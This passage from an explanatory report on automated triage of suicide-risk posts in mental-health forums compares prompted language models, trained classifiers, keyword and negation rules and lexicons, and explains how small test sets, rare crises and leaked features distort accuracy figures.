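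The best version of the moderation service reached a macro-F1 of 0.395 (95% CI 0.354 to 0.439), while the best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.562 (95% CI 0.519 to 0.599). The moderation service gave far too many posts the top level, Attempt, including 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts, so a moderator working from its ranking would find posts by people with no plan mixed in with posts by people saying goodbye.

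The gap disappears when the task is only to sort posts into the upper and lower halves of the scale. The moderation service scored an F1 of 0.860 for the two upper levels, and Haiku scored 0.836. Both scores are not far above the 0.79 that a program would get by putting every post in those levels, because about 65% of the posts belonged there.

All 516 posts came from a forum about suicide, so the results are weak evidence of how well these systems would find urgent posts among threads about exams and television. Krishnan and colleagues partly addressed this with 405 single sentences written by a clinician, many of which expressed ordinary happiness, sadness or anger. The moderation service's score for the upper half fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 on these sentences, while the prompted models scored between 0.84 and 0.93. However, short, tidy sentences are easier to classify than real posts.

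Newer and more expensive models were no better on the Reddit posts. GPT-5.5 scored 0.505 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.520, but their confidence intervals overlap with Haiku's, so the order of the three is uncertain. Asking Haiku to reason step by step lowered its score to 0.435. On the clinician's sentences, GPT-5.5 came first with 0.737, compared with Haiku's 0.671. These results suggest that extra reasoning may help with short statements but lead models away from the criteria in long, rambling posts. The benchmark does not cover the successors to GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

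Small changes to the prompt made little difference. Three versions for one Gemini model, including one with an instruction to choose the higher level when in doubt, scored within 0.02 of each other. Adding labelled examples to Haiku's prompt barely changed macro-F1 either, but with 32 examples the average distance from the psychiatrist's level fell from 0.53 to 0.44 of a level.

The main limitation is that one psychiatrist wrote the scale, labelled all 516 posts and wrote the prompt. He finished the scale and the prompt before labelling anything, so he could not have fitted the prompt to the labels. But models given a prompt in his words may well match his judgements better than another clinician's. Krishnan and colleagues also did not run the same models with a prompt that left the levels undefined, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the written criteria and how much from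 using a general language model.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. In July 2026, Haiku cost $1.05 per thousand posts and took roughly half a second per post, so labelling the 1,063 posts of ReachOut's busiest week would have cost about $1.12. Fable 5 cost about seven times as much and took more than eight seconds per post.

### Training or prompting

Krishnan and colleagues also trained four conventional classifiers on their posts, with about 413 posts in each training round. The best, which used features from a model pretrained on mental-health posts, scored 0.487, below every prompted model except one small one and the version of Haiku that reasoned step by step. The two word-count classifiers never predicted Ideation, since each had only about 43 examples of that category. But one of them had the second-highest accuracy in the comparison, 0.568, because it did well on the two largest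 groups.

The training could have been better, because the researchers lacked the hardware to adjust the pretrained models and trained only a simple classifier on top of them. Teams in a 2026 competition did adjust large models, using the 1,635 Reddit posts that Shelat and colleagues studied. The four levels had the same names as Krishnan's, but different annotators assigned them, using somewhat different definitions.

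Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, adapted open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training all the parameters on so few posts would take a lot of computation and risk overfitting, so they compressed each model, froze its original parameters and trained a small set of additional ones. They put the definitions of the levels in the prompt. Each model then fitted on a single graphics processor. Their classifiers scored between 0.82 and 0.84 on weighted F1, which gives common labels more influence than macro-F1 does. A smaller model pretrained on mental-health text scored 0.76 when they trained it on the same posts.

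Li, Li and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, did something similar with a newer 27-billion-parameter model. They gave the model a written card for each level, with a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and the levels people most often confuse with it. Macro-F1 was 0.80, and rose to 0.82 when they based the decision on the model's internal numbers instead of its one-word answer. Recall on Attempt, the gravest level, rose from 0.67 to 0.74, so even the better version put about a quarter of those posts at a lower level.

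These scores are much higher than the 0.56 in Krishnan's benchmark, but the posts and labels differ too much for a direct comparison. The competition's levels depended largely on whether a post explicitly mentioned suicide, a plan or an attempt, which is probably easier to determine from the text than a psychiatrist's overall judgement.

On the 24 circumstances, Shelat and colleagues found that a prompted 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.404, while a much smaller trained model scored 0.642. The two setups differed in several ways, including whether the model received written definitions. Those definitions seem to matter a great deal for trained models too. Giving a model the annotators' definition of each circumstance and training it to judge whether the post matched raised its score from 0.380 to 0.617 with the same training posts, a far larger gain than from any other change the researchers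 tested.

With thousands of labels, training has a clearer advantage over prompting. Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, prompted models to identify emotions in about 6,000 Reddit posts. The best one scored a macro-F1 of 0.70, against 0.76 for a model that other researchers had trained on most of those posts.

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) reported a wider gap on about 232,000 posts. A trained model reached an F1 of 97.4%, while GPT-5 scored between 71% and 88%, depending on the prompt. The lowest score came from a prompt telling GPT-5 to be extremely sensitive. With that prompt, GPT-5 caught almost every suicidal post but flagged so many others that its F1 was only slightly above the 67% that flagging every post would score on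 this evenly balanced set.

Those 232,000 posts were labelled by forum, not judged individually. Every post from SuicideWatch counted as suicidal and every post from a general forum for teenagers as not suicidal, so the model may partly have learned to tell the forums apart. Its recall fell from 96.7% to 88.5% on 1,605 artificial posts that expressed suicidal thoughts only indirectly.

A forum can combine the two methods. Shelat and colleagues trained models for most of the work, but used a 72-billion-parameter model they had not fine-tuned, with the definitions in its prompt, to decide which posts described an actual attempt. Their trained models handled that level worst, and the overall score improved slightly. A forum with 40 labelled crises could also start with a prompt, based on its own labelling flowchart, and use the 40 posts to find which crises the prompt misses.

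## How noisy vocabulary distorts the ranking

Asgari, Nasiriany and Mofrad (2016), in *Text Analysis and Automatic Triage of Posts in a Mental Health Forum*, gave their classifier 55,758 features for the words in the body of a post. They trained it on 947 labelled ReachOut posts, or one post for every 59 word features. They also published the 50 features the classifier relied on most. Some of these probably reflect how people in distress write, while others reflect one member's habits or things that happened after the post went up.

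The classifier was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts posts with yes-or-no questions, such as whether "you" has more than a certain weight. A useful question produces groups in which most posts share a label. Impurity measures how mixed a group is, commonly as the chance that two posts drawn from it have different labels. A feature's importance is its share of the total impurity removed by all the questions.

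| Feature | Rank | Importance | Green | Amber | Red | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you" in the post | 1 | 0.068 | 16.9 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| "to" in the post | 2 | 0.059 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| "re" in the subject line | 3 | 0.053 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Number of likes | 4 | 0.027 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Number of views | 9 | 0.016 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 114 |
| "anymore" in the post | 12 | 0.013 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 2.59 | 4.71 |
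| Hour of posting | 17 | 0.010 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| One particular author | 31 | 0.007 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The last four columns give the average value for each label. For words, this is the average TF-IDF weight.

"You" is probably a real signal, because members who support someone else write it a lot and the judges' flowchart labels most supportive posts green. It fails when a member in danger writes to others, as in the invented post "You've all been so kind to me, thank you, goodbye". "Re" probably comes from the "Re:" that forum software puts in front of replies, so it separates replies from posts that open a thread. People who need help may be more likely to open one. "To" is harder to explain, though phrases like "I want to" and "I don't know how to" may account for some of it.

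The author feature is a poor predictor on a forum with new members. Judging from the averages, one person wrote about 12 of the 39 crisis posts in the training set. The same person wrote about 82 green posts, so a classifier that learned to treat the name as a warning would raise false alarms on those posts.

### Chance associations

With so many words and so few posts, some words will seem to predict urgency by luck. Suppose 5,000 words have nothing to do with urgency and each appears in two of the labelled posts. About 16% of the training posts were red or crisis, so around 120 of these words would appear only in urgent posts, and about eight only in crisis posts. To a classifier, those eight would look more reliable than "anymore", which sometimes appears in green posts.

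Common features can mislead too. Crisis posts went up 1.3 hours earlier in the day than green ones on average, but posting times varied so much that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 17. A forest can also split posts at any hour, so it has many chances to find a cut that fits the training posts by chance. The importance scores come from those same posts and do not show whether a feature helps on new ones. A better check is to shuffle one feature among held-out posts and see how far the model's score falls.

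Importance is also split between related features. The average hour of posting and average hour of last edit are identical for every label, so the two columns are almost certainly near copies. Their combined importance of 0.018 would put the hour ninth on the list, just ahead of the number of views.

The forest's overall results look less impressive when compared with simply labelling every post green. In cross-validation, the forest labelled 71% of posts correctly. Asgari and colleagues compared this with a support vector machine that scored 42%, but labelling every post green would have scored 58%. On 241 of the competition's test posts, only one of which was a crisis, the forest scored 79%, while labelling every post green would have scored 69%.

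### Information that arrives after the post

Posts gather likes and views over time, but triage has to happen just after a member submits a post, when it has none. In the competition, posts in both the training and test sets came with the totals they had gathered since publication. Classifiers therefore scored higher on the test for using information that would not be available on the live forum.

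For example, suppose a classifier sorts 100 test posts, 30 of which need attention. It catches 24 of them and wrongly flags 10 of the 70 green posts, for an F1 of 0.75. Suppose also that it didn't flag 12 of the other green posts only because they had likes. On the live forum, every new post has zero likes, so those 12 become false alarms. Recall stays at 80%, but precision falls from 71% to 52% and F1 from 0.75 to 0.63.

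The effect in Asgari's case is unknown because the paper gives no results without these features. Likes and views together accounted for about 4% of total importance, so the effect may have been modest.

Replies also distort the ranking. In *Triaging Mental Health Forum Posts*, Cohan, Young and Goharian (2016) added features from other members' posts before and after the post being ranked, and macro-F1 rose from 0.367 to 0.403 in cross-validation. Some of that gain may have come from worried replies, which do not exist when the post first needs ranking. Cohan's 2017 classifier did not use later replies.

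In the 2017 competition, ten of the 25 most important features in Altszyler and colleagues' data described posts that mentioned the author within a window of ten posts. The researchers do not specify whether that window could include later posts. They also dropped 726 words and word pairs because they were rare in posts from the test period, which a forum could do only after seeing those posts.

### Misspellings and private codes

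In the invented post "cant do this anymroe", a word-count classifier treats "anymroe" as unrelated to "anymore", even if it has learned a lot about the correct spelling. If no training post contained the misspelling, the word contributes nothing to the score.

Software can also damage correctly spelled words. Asgari's top 50 includes "don", evidently the first half of "don't", and "can", which had an average weight of 12.0 in crisis posts and 3.4 in green ones. Much of that weight probably came from "can't" with its ending cut off. If so, the classifier could not distinguish "I can keep myself safe" from "I can't keep myself safe". "Cant" without the apostrophe survived as a separate word, and it was most common in red posts and rare in crisis posts.

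Coded language is harder to detect, because every word may be ordinary and correctly spelled. If members of a group said "bad weather" when they wanted to hurt themselves, a classifier would classify "Bad weather again, third day running" as small talk.

Some online communities use coded language to discuss self-harm. *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* (2025) cites research on Tumblr that found terms with little meaning to outsiders, which the researchers suspected were meant to keep self-harm secret. *Digital mental health and hidden support* (2025) found indirect or coded wording in TikTok posts about self-injury. About 82% of the titles mentioned no mental illness, and none of the posts carried a sensitive-content notice from the platform.

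Blocking a word can encourage new ones. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (2021) reports that after Instagram blocked searches for one self-harm hashtag, altered versions appeared, and the number of results for them grew substantially over 150 days. *Social Media Use and Mental Health*, apparently drawing on the same research, reports that only a third of the ambiguous hashtags triggered a content warning in 2014.

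Members of a support forum have less reason to evade a ranking than a ban, since a high rank brings a reply. But at ReachOut, a disclosure could also lead to a report to child protection, and a teenager who feared that might well choose vaguer words.

### Jokes and exaggeration

"Three essays due Monday, bury me now lol" is a complaint about homework. "lol doubt I'll be around on Monday anyway" might be a joke or a disclosure, and a moderator can't tell which from the "lol".

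Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, tested a small pretrained language model on private Instagram conversations that 151 people aged 13 to 21 had donated for research. The model identified messages about suicide or self-harm with 99% accuracy, which fell to 88% when the researchers removed the obvious keywords. Most of the added errors were false alarms, as precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80 and recall only from 0.98 to 0.95.

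Sorting the messages by meaning was harder. The model had to separate people's disclosures about themselves from talk about others and from exaggeration. It caught 73% of the personal disclosures when it saw one message at a time. Of the 83 errors the researchers broke down, 39 were real disclosures that the model took for exaggeration, and only 15 were exaggerations that it took for real disclosures. Missing a real disclosure is the worse error in triage because it moves a person at risk down the list.

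Including the surrounding conversation raised recall on personal disclosures to 79%. But some of the helpful context came after the post, such as a friend begging the writer not to do it, or somebody laughing. A forum could use these clues by rescoring a post whenever a reply arrives, although the first ranking would still lack them. The scores may also be somewhat high, because the researchers more than doubled the dataset with reworded copies and don't say whether copies of one conversation could end up in both the training and test sets.

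In *Just a Scratch*, Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained language models to tell casual mentions of self-harm from serious intent, partly by teaching them what emojis can mean in such posts. They compiled a guide to 100 emojis, which a psychiatrist checked. Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.74 with instructions alone and 0.83 after ordinary training. Training it to mark the casual and serious phrases as well raised the score to 0.84, and adding the emoji guide raised it to 0.88.

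The dataset makes the distinction look clearer than it is. All 2,707 of its harmless posts contained a casual mention, but only 34 of the 2,499 self-harm posts did. A model could learn to treat jokes as a sign of safety, even though people also joke about things they intend to do. Hopeful wording can also mislead a model. Two of the three trained models classed a post as harmless, although its author wrote of struggling with self-harm again, because they gave more weight to its mentions of hope and recovery.

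Recognising a figure of speech and judging danger may also be separate skills. *FigSIM* (2026) tested models on memes about suicide that used metaphor, puns or irony. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at naming the figure of speech, while Gemini 3 Pro was the best at judging severity. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that the large models of the time also had serious difficulty with suicidal thoughts that people only implied.

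### Negation and keyword rules

The simplest way to find urgent posts is a keyword rule, which raises an alert when a post contains a phrase such as "hurt myself". To avoid flagging "I would never hurt myself", developers usually have the rule cancel the alert when a negating word appears nearby.

The result depends heavily on how far a rule searches for a negation. Ferraro, Loo Gee and colleagues checked only the word immediately before a keyword in their 2020 classifier, *Lightme*. Altszyler and colleagues looked for negations within windows of 15 and 50 words around a phrase. They counted a phrase only if the pronouns were all first-person, and took their phrases from a Reddit forum to avoid tailoring them to the training posts. Other rules stop at the end of the sentence. The table applies these four approaches to invented posts.

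| Post | Word before | 15 words | 50 words | Same sentence | A moderator's likely view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know who else to tell. Every night this week I've been awake thinking that I want to hurt myself." | Alert | Alert | No alert | Alert | Crisis |
| "I promise I'm not going to hurt myself." | Alert | No alert | No alert | No alert | Depends on the thread |
| "I can't promise I won't hurt myself." | No alert | No alert | No alert | No alert | Crisis |

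All four rules miss the last post because its two negations signal danger only in combination. A list of first-person phrases also misses "my sister says she wants to hurt herself", which ReachOut would have labelled a crisis.

Medical researchers have worked on negation for longer. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* explains NegEx, a widely used program with three lists of phrases: those that negate what follows, such as "no signs of", those that negate what came before, such as "unlikely", and those that only look like negations. *A Novel Technique to Identify Intimate Partner Violence in a Hospital Setting* used a simpler version in which a word such as "denies" negates everything up to the next stopping point, for example a full stop. That works on tidy notes, but "dont know what to do i want to hurt myself" has no full stop to keep the negation from reaching "hurt myself".

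Even clinical notes produce many false alarms. In *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records* (2018), reviewers confirmed suicidal behaviour in only 30% of the women the software flagged. Most of the false alarms came from misread details, especially negation. Doctors often wrote "suicidal behavior: none", which the negation detector NegEx did not recognise.

*Developing a Natural Language Processing tool to identify perinatal self-harm* describes a more precise method, which uses the grammar of each sentence to find the verb that a negation applies to. It can handle "she did not report harming herself", but it would probably still cancel the alert on "I can't promise I won't hurt myself", because "won't" does apply to "hurt".

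A deeper problem with cancelling alerts is that a denial is also information. Somebody who promises not to hurt themselves has raised the subject, and people at risk often deny it. A safer rule would lower a post's rank slightly and leave it on the moderators' list.

### Quotations and long posts

Members often quote a post before answering it. If one writes "I feel completely hopeless tonight" and another quotes the line and adds "Sending hugs, I've been there", a classifier that reads the whole text will score the supporter's post as if the supporter were hopeless. Altszyler and colleagues removed quotations that the forum software had marked, but this method misses song lyrics and sentences that members copy by hand.

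Written criteria can cover such cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives instructions for labelling suicidal intent in conversations with chatbots. The instructions exclude figures of speech, past intentions and documents addressed to somebody else, and use song lyrics as an example of what not to label. A forum could not adopt them unchanged, because they also exclude danger to other people, which counts as a crisis at ReachOut, and because a member who posts a bleak lyric with "this is me tonight" is describing their own state.

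Length causes a different kind of error. In an invented example, a 20-sentence post describes a bus journey, a cousin's birthday and the dog, then ends "Anyway, I don't think I'll be here for the next one." If a classifier averages over its sentences, the last one has only a twentieth of the weight it would have alone.

Cohan and colleagues found that many of the serious posts their 2016 classifier missed were long and mostly neutral or positive, with a short passage about self-harm. They tried measuring emotion sentence by sentence and adding more warning phrases, but neither solved the problem. Adding separate features for the last sentence to a model that used only the post's words raised macro-F1 only from 0.367 to 0.376. These features do not help when the writer follows the disclosure with a sign-off such as "night all x".

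Another option is to score every sentence and keep the highest score, as Howard's classifier partly did. Long posts are then more likely to set off a false alarm. If each harmless sentence has a 1% chance of doing so, a harmless post of 20 sentences has an 18% chance.

### Lexicons at ReachOut

A lexicon is a list of words that people have sorted in advance, for example by emotion. Its categories do not come from the labelled posts, so it should be less prone to chance associations. In *Lightme*, Ferraro, Loo Gee and colleagues (2020) tested this on the 2017 ReachOut data with lists of emotional, offensive and mental-health words. They used only the text of each post, not the thread or the author's history.

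| Features | Macro-F1 | Flagged F1 | Crisis F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicons only | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Lexicons with negation check | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Word weights and lexicons | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Word weights and lexicons with negation check | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| All features | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Altszyler's classifiers | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The last row gives the figures Ferraro and colleagues reported, which come from different classifiers. Altszyler's team reached a best macro-F1 of 0.46.

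With lexicons alone, the classifier had a crisis F1 of 0.04, which means it found hardly any of the 42 crises in the test set. Most of the performance came from the word weights. The lead over Altszyler on crises, 0.52 against 0.48, could be due to about two posts, but Altszyler led by much more on flagged posts.

Oddly, the negation check ruined one classifier and improved another. The check was crude, since the published list of negating words includes "never" and "can't" but lacks "not" and the common misspelling "cant". Ferraro and colleagues did no error analysis, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

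The word lists were crude too. The self-harm list included "hurt" by itself, so "I hurt my ankle at netball" would match. When the researchers read 40 crisis posts, they found patterns that no word list captures. Long posts often moved from despair to coping and back, and some posters told a story or asked how to help somebody else. The researchers suggested ways to turn these patterns into features but did not test them.

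### Words that outperformed "suicide"

With far more data, odd words can be reliable signals. Crisis Text Line, an American service in which volunteer counsellors answer text messages, moves the people at greatest risk to the front of its queue. In 2017, the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *AI Figured out the Word People Text* reported that its algorithm used 9,000 words and word combinations from 22 million messages. That is about 2,400 messages for each word or combination, whereas Asgari's classifier had 59 words for each post.

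Many words predicted danger better than "suicide" did. In Wollner's *To: Anyone. Help Me* (2017), the chief executive, Nancy Lublin, said that a call to the emergency services was sixteen times as likely when some everyday words appeared. According to The Living Library's *This emoji could mean your suicide risk is high, according to AI*, a later analysis of 129 million messages found ratios of 4.4 for one emoji and two to three for several words. The ratios may be lower because the words or methods differed. They would also be expected to fall if the early ratio was the most extreme of thousands, since extreme results tend to shrink with more data.

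Most of the strongest predictors were practical. This makes sense, because people mention suicide when they talk about the news, a friend or their own past, while practical details may show that somebody has started to prepare. Other predictors are puzzling. Business Insider's *The unexpected red-flag words and emojis suicide counselors look for* lists "vampire" and "11:11", and quotes the service's chief data scientist, Bob Filbin, as saying that why a word predicts risk matters less than the fact that it does.

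Filbin's view is reasonable for ordering a queue, provided that somebody keeps checking the predictions. But a service that does not know why "vampire" predicts danger cannot tell when the word will stop predicting it. If the word came from a television series or a private joke, for example, the signal could disappear when people stop referring to the series or joke.

The service later replaced the word list with neural networks that read each person's opening messages. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that the networks identified 86% of people at severe, imminent risk. It gives no figure for false alarms, so readers cannot judge how much of the queue the networks had to flag to reach that rate.

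### Reducing the noise

Splitting words into short runs of letters helps with misspellings. "Anymore" contains the three-letter runs any, nym, ymo, mor and ore, and "anymroe" shares the first two, so a classifier can connect them. It may also connect "skill" with "kill". Adding letter runs to word counts creates still more features, which leads to more chance associations when there are only a few hundred posts. Letter runs don't help with codes such as "bad weather".

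Pretraining on the forum's unlabelled posts deals with more of the problem, but how much depends on the method. Asgari's simple word representations, trained on about 65,000 posts, did no better than word counts. Howard's pretrained language model did much better than earlier entries, though it failed to transfer to Reddit. A model can learn a coded term this way only if members use it often enough, and in contexts that reveal its meaning.

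The problem of information from the future has a more certain solution. For each feature, developers can use the forum's logs to rebuild the value it had at the moment of posting, or drop the feature if the logs do not show it. The test score may fall, but it will be closer to what moderators would see. Removing author names stops a classifier from treating one member's name as a warning, but it also discards a history that might sometimes help.

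Moderators often know codes, abbreviations and emojis that an outsider would miss, and they can keep a list of them. Ferraro's results suggest that such a list would do poorly as the whole classifier. It may be more useful as a glossary for a language model, like Ghosh's emoji guide. If the list can only raise a post's rank, an outdated entry makes moderators read a few extra posts. Somebody has to update the list as meanings change, and if it leaks, members could learn which words to avoid.

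No list will cover experiences that rarely appear in the data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) warn that classifiers can lean too heavily on common topics such as hopelessness and respond too weakly to rare ones such as racism or immigration. They examined a model trained on artificial posts about neglected topics and 30% of a set of real Reddit posts. Inside this model, topics such as immigration and financial crisis were more clearly separated from unrelated text than in a model trained on the real posts alone. This is encouraging but does not show that the model would miss fewer people who write about those topics. A forum would have to test that on its own members' posts. Krishnan and colleagues also warn that errors may fall disproportionately on particular groups.

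## Measuring accuracy when urgent posts are rare

In the 2016 competition on ReachOut's posts, 15 teams entered 60 sets of predictions. The test set contained one crisis post, and every team's best entry missed it. Milne and colleagues ranked the entries by macro-F1 over crisis, red and amber, so the winning score was

(0 + 0.65 + 0.61) ÷ 3 = 0.42

Kim's team, Malmasi's team and Brew, who entered alone, tied on that score, and two more teams were within 0.02. The median was 0.34. The organisers' simple baseline, built from counts of words and word pairs, scored 0.31. Leaving out the crisis label would have raised Kim's score from 0.42 to 0.63. With the label included, a team that found no crisis posts but labelled every other post correctly could have scored no more than 0.67.

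The 2016 test set almost certainly had 241 posts, although the organisers' overview gives a total of 280. The overview's rows list 1 crisis, 27 red, 47 amber and 166 green posts, which add up to 241. The 2017 competition's training set had 40 crisis, 137 red, 296 amber and 715 green posts, exactly the sum of the 2016 training and test rows. If 241 is right, urgent posts (crisis and red) made up 11.6% of the test set, rather than the 10% that a total of 280 implies.

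### One post and a gap of 0.23

The classifier that ReachOut later deployed scored 0.65 on the same test posts, far above the 2016 winners, but it had no such lead on the two broader measures.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 | Flagged F1 | Urgent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's team | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Malmasi's team | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Brew | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ReachOut's live classifier | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

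In their 2019 evaluation, Milne and colleagues ranked the live classifier fourth on urgent posts, but that ranking covers only these four systems. Two other 2016 teams also scored above 0.60, so the classifier would have come sixth in the full competition.

The single crisis post can explain how a classifier with average results on urgent posts led by so much on macro-F1. If the live classifier had missed that post, it would have needed an average F1 of about 0.98 on red and amber to reach its macro-F1 of 0.65, which its urgent F1 of 0.60 rules out. It must therefore have caught the crisis post, but this doesn't show how many other posts it wrongly labelled as crises.

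| False alarms on the crisis label | Crisis F1 | Average of red and amber F1 needed for 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

The three winners averaged 0.63 or 0.64 on red and amber. If the live classifier caught the crisis post with one false alarm, that would account for the whole gap, even if it was no better than the winners at anything else. This is an inference, because the evaluation's main results don't include a separate score for crisis. Likewise, if Kim's team had caught the crisis post with one false alarm, its score would have risen from 0.42 to 0.64.

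Milne and colleagues noted this problem in 2016. They wrote that any entry that correctly labelled the only crisis post, with reasonable precision, would probably have far outscored the others. They also thought that teams that had tuned their classifiers to find crises might have been at a slight disadvantage, because those classifiers assign more crisis labels and there was only one crisis post to find.

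A classifier that catches one crisis out of one has a recall of 100%, but an exact 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from 2.5% to 100%. The result is therefore almost useless for predicting how many of next month's crises the classifier would find.

### What 42 crisis posts can show

The 2017 test set was much more informative. Of its 400 posts, 42 were crises, 48 red, 94 amber and 216 green. The best crisis F1 among the 251 entries was 0.484, from a classifier that Altszyler and colleagues built. Different classifiers came first on macro-F1, flagged, urgent and crisis, so the people running a forum have to decide which measure matters most to them before they look at the results.

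An F1 of 0.484 on 42 crises does not reveal how many people a classifier missed. All three of these invented results round to that score:

| Posts labelled crisis | Real crises among them | Crises missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 27 | 75% | 36% |
| 49 | 22 | 20 | 45% | 52% |
| 86 | 31 | 11 | 36% | 74% |

The classifier in the last row gives moderators 66 more posts to read than the one in the first row, and it finds 16 more people in danger. A published comparison should therefore give precision and recall separately or, better, the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

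Small differences in F1 mean little here, because a single post could have reversed the order of the top two classifiers. The classifier in the first row scored 0.484 on crises and the runner-up scored 0.480. If the first had missed one more crisis, its F1 would have fallen to 0.459.

The usual approximate 95% interval for recall depends on the number of crises, n, and not on the total number of posts:

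recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ n)

For a classifier that catches 21 of the 42 crises, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 42), or 0.15, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Adding a thousand more green posts to the test set would not narrow that range.

Narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points would take about 385 crisis posts. If 1% of posts are crises, finding that many would require labeling about 38,500 randomly chosen posts, more than a year's worth at the 2017 rate of ReachOut's forum.

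The uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives, because it assumes that the posts are independent. One member may write several crisis posts in similar words, as one author seems to have done in the 2016 training set, and a classifier will tend to catch or miss them together. Disagreements between the judges also add uncertainty.

There is no equally simple formula for the confidence interval of F1. Krishnan and colleagues used the bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new test set. They picked 516 posts at random from their 516, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The intervals of most neighbouring methods overlapped, and on the smallest label, with 54 posts, a few posts changed the F1 noticeably.

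Overlapping confidence intervals do not prove that two classifiers are equally good. When both have labelled the same posts, it is better to compare them only on the crises that one caught and the other missed. Suppose one catches 24 of 42 crises and the other catches 20, with six caught only by the first and two only by the second. If the classifiers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would turn up about 29% of the time. A forum with this result would do better to choose on cost or ease of use.

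Macro-F1 has another weakness, which a larger test set would not fix. It gives no more credit for labelling a crisis post red, which a moderator will read within the hour, than for labelling it green, which may never reach the to-do list. Krishnan and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model came within one level of the psychiatrist's label. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, did so for 92.8% of posts, more than any other method, although its macro-F1 was only 0.498. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the best macro-F1, did so for 88.8%. For a ranking that moderators read from the top, Llama's smaller errors might matter more than Haiku's extra exact matches.

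### The same classifier at two base rates

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of crises and wrongly labels 2% of all other posts as crises. The table shows how far its precision falls when the share of crises in 10,000 posts drops from 10.5%, as in the 2017 test set, to 1%. ReachOut's classifier found a share of about 1% on the live forum after moderators had been trained.

| | 10.5% crises | 1% crises |
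|---|---|---|
| Crisis posts | 1,050 | 100 |
| Crises caught | 840 | 80 |
| Other posts | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 179 | 198 |
| Precision | 82% | 29% |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds that an alert is real = odds that any post is a crisis × (recall ÷ false alarm rate)

Recall divided by the false alarm rate is 0.80 ÷ 0.02, or 40. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a post is a crisis are 1 to 99, so the odds that an alert is real are 40 to 99, a probability of 29%. To raise that probability back to 82% without losing recall, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from one post in 50 to about one in 580.

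The 2017 test set is very unlikely to be an ordinary sample of the forum. Between 5 August and 27 November 2016, early in the period it covers, the live classifier labelled 37 of 10,183 posts as crises and 704 as red. If 10.5% of those posts had been crises, as in the test set, there would have been about 1,070, more than the 741 the classifier labelled red or crisis. The organisers probably added urgent posts deliberately, since 400 ordinary posts might have contained only four crises.

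A forum can estimate its live precision from such a test set, but it should measure the false-alarm rate for each label separately and weight the rates by the live mix of labels. Red posts are the easiest to mistake for crises, and the test set had a larger share of them than the live forum. Suppose a classifier wrongly puts 20% of red posts, 3% of amber posts and 0.2% of green posts in the crisis group. It would raise 3.2 false alarms per 100 posts with the test set's mix of labels, but 2.2 with the mix that ReachOut's classifier assigned after moderator training. That live mix is only an estimate, and a forum can learn how many crises it missed only by having people check a random sample of low-ranked posts.

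Crisis services receive a much higher share of urgent messages than forums do. *FAIIR* (2024), which describes a language model for a youth mental health text service, reports that about 13% of conversations carried a high-risk flag and almost all the others a medium-risk one. An automatic rule assigned these flags by looking for certain words in the first message, so the 13% does not measure how many people were in imminent danger. If 13% of messages were urgent, the classifier in the table would have a precision of 86%. A classifier tested at such a service and then moved to a forum would raise many more false alarms per real crisis.

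Whether 29% precision is too low depends on how much harm a false alarm does. On a forum with 97 posts a day, the classifier would flag fewer than three a day as crises, and a moderator could read them in a few minutes. Hospitals have accepted far lower precision. Diagnostics World (2021) reported on a model that predicts suicide attempts from health records. Among the patients it placed in the highest risk group, one in 271 came back for treatment after an attempt. Its developers estimated that a face-to-face screening takes about a minute, so screening the whole group would take about four and a half hours for each patient who came back after an attempt. They also estimated that using the model to screen the lowest-risk group would free 50 hours of clinicians' time a month. A precision of 29% would be indefensible, however, if every alert led to a call to the police.

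### Urgent posts found within a reading budget

Labels also do not rank posts within a risk level. After the training sessions, ReachOut's classifier labelled about 22 posts a day amber and 7 red, and moderators still had to decide which to open first. According to slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, suicide risk labels likewise do not rank people within a risk level.

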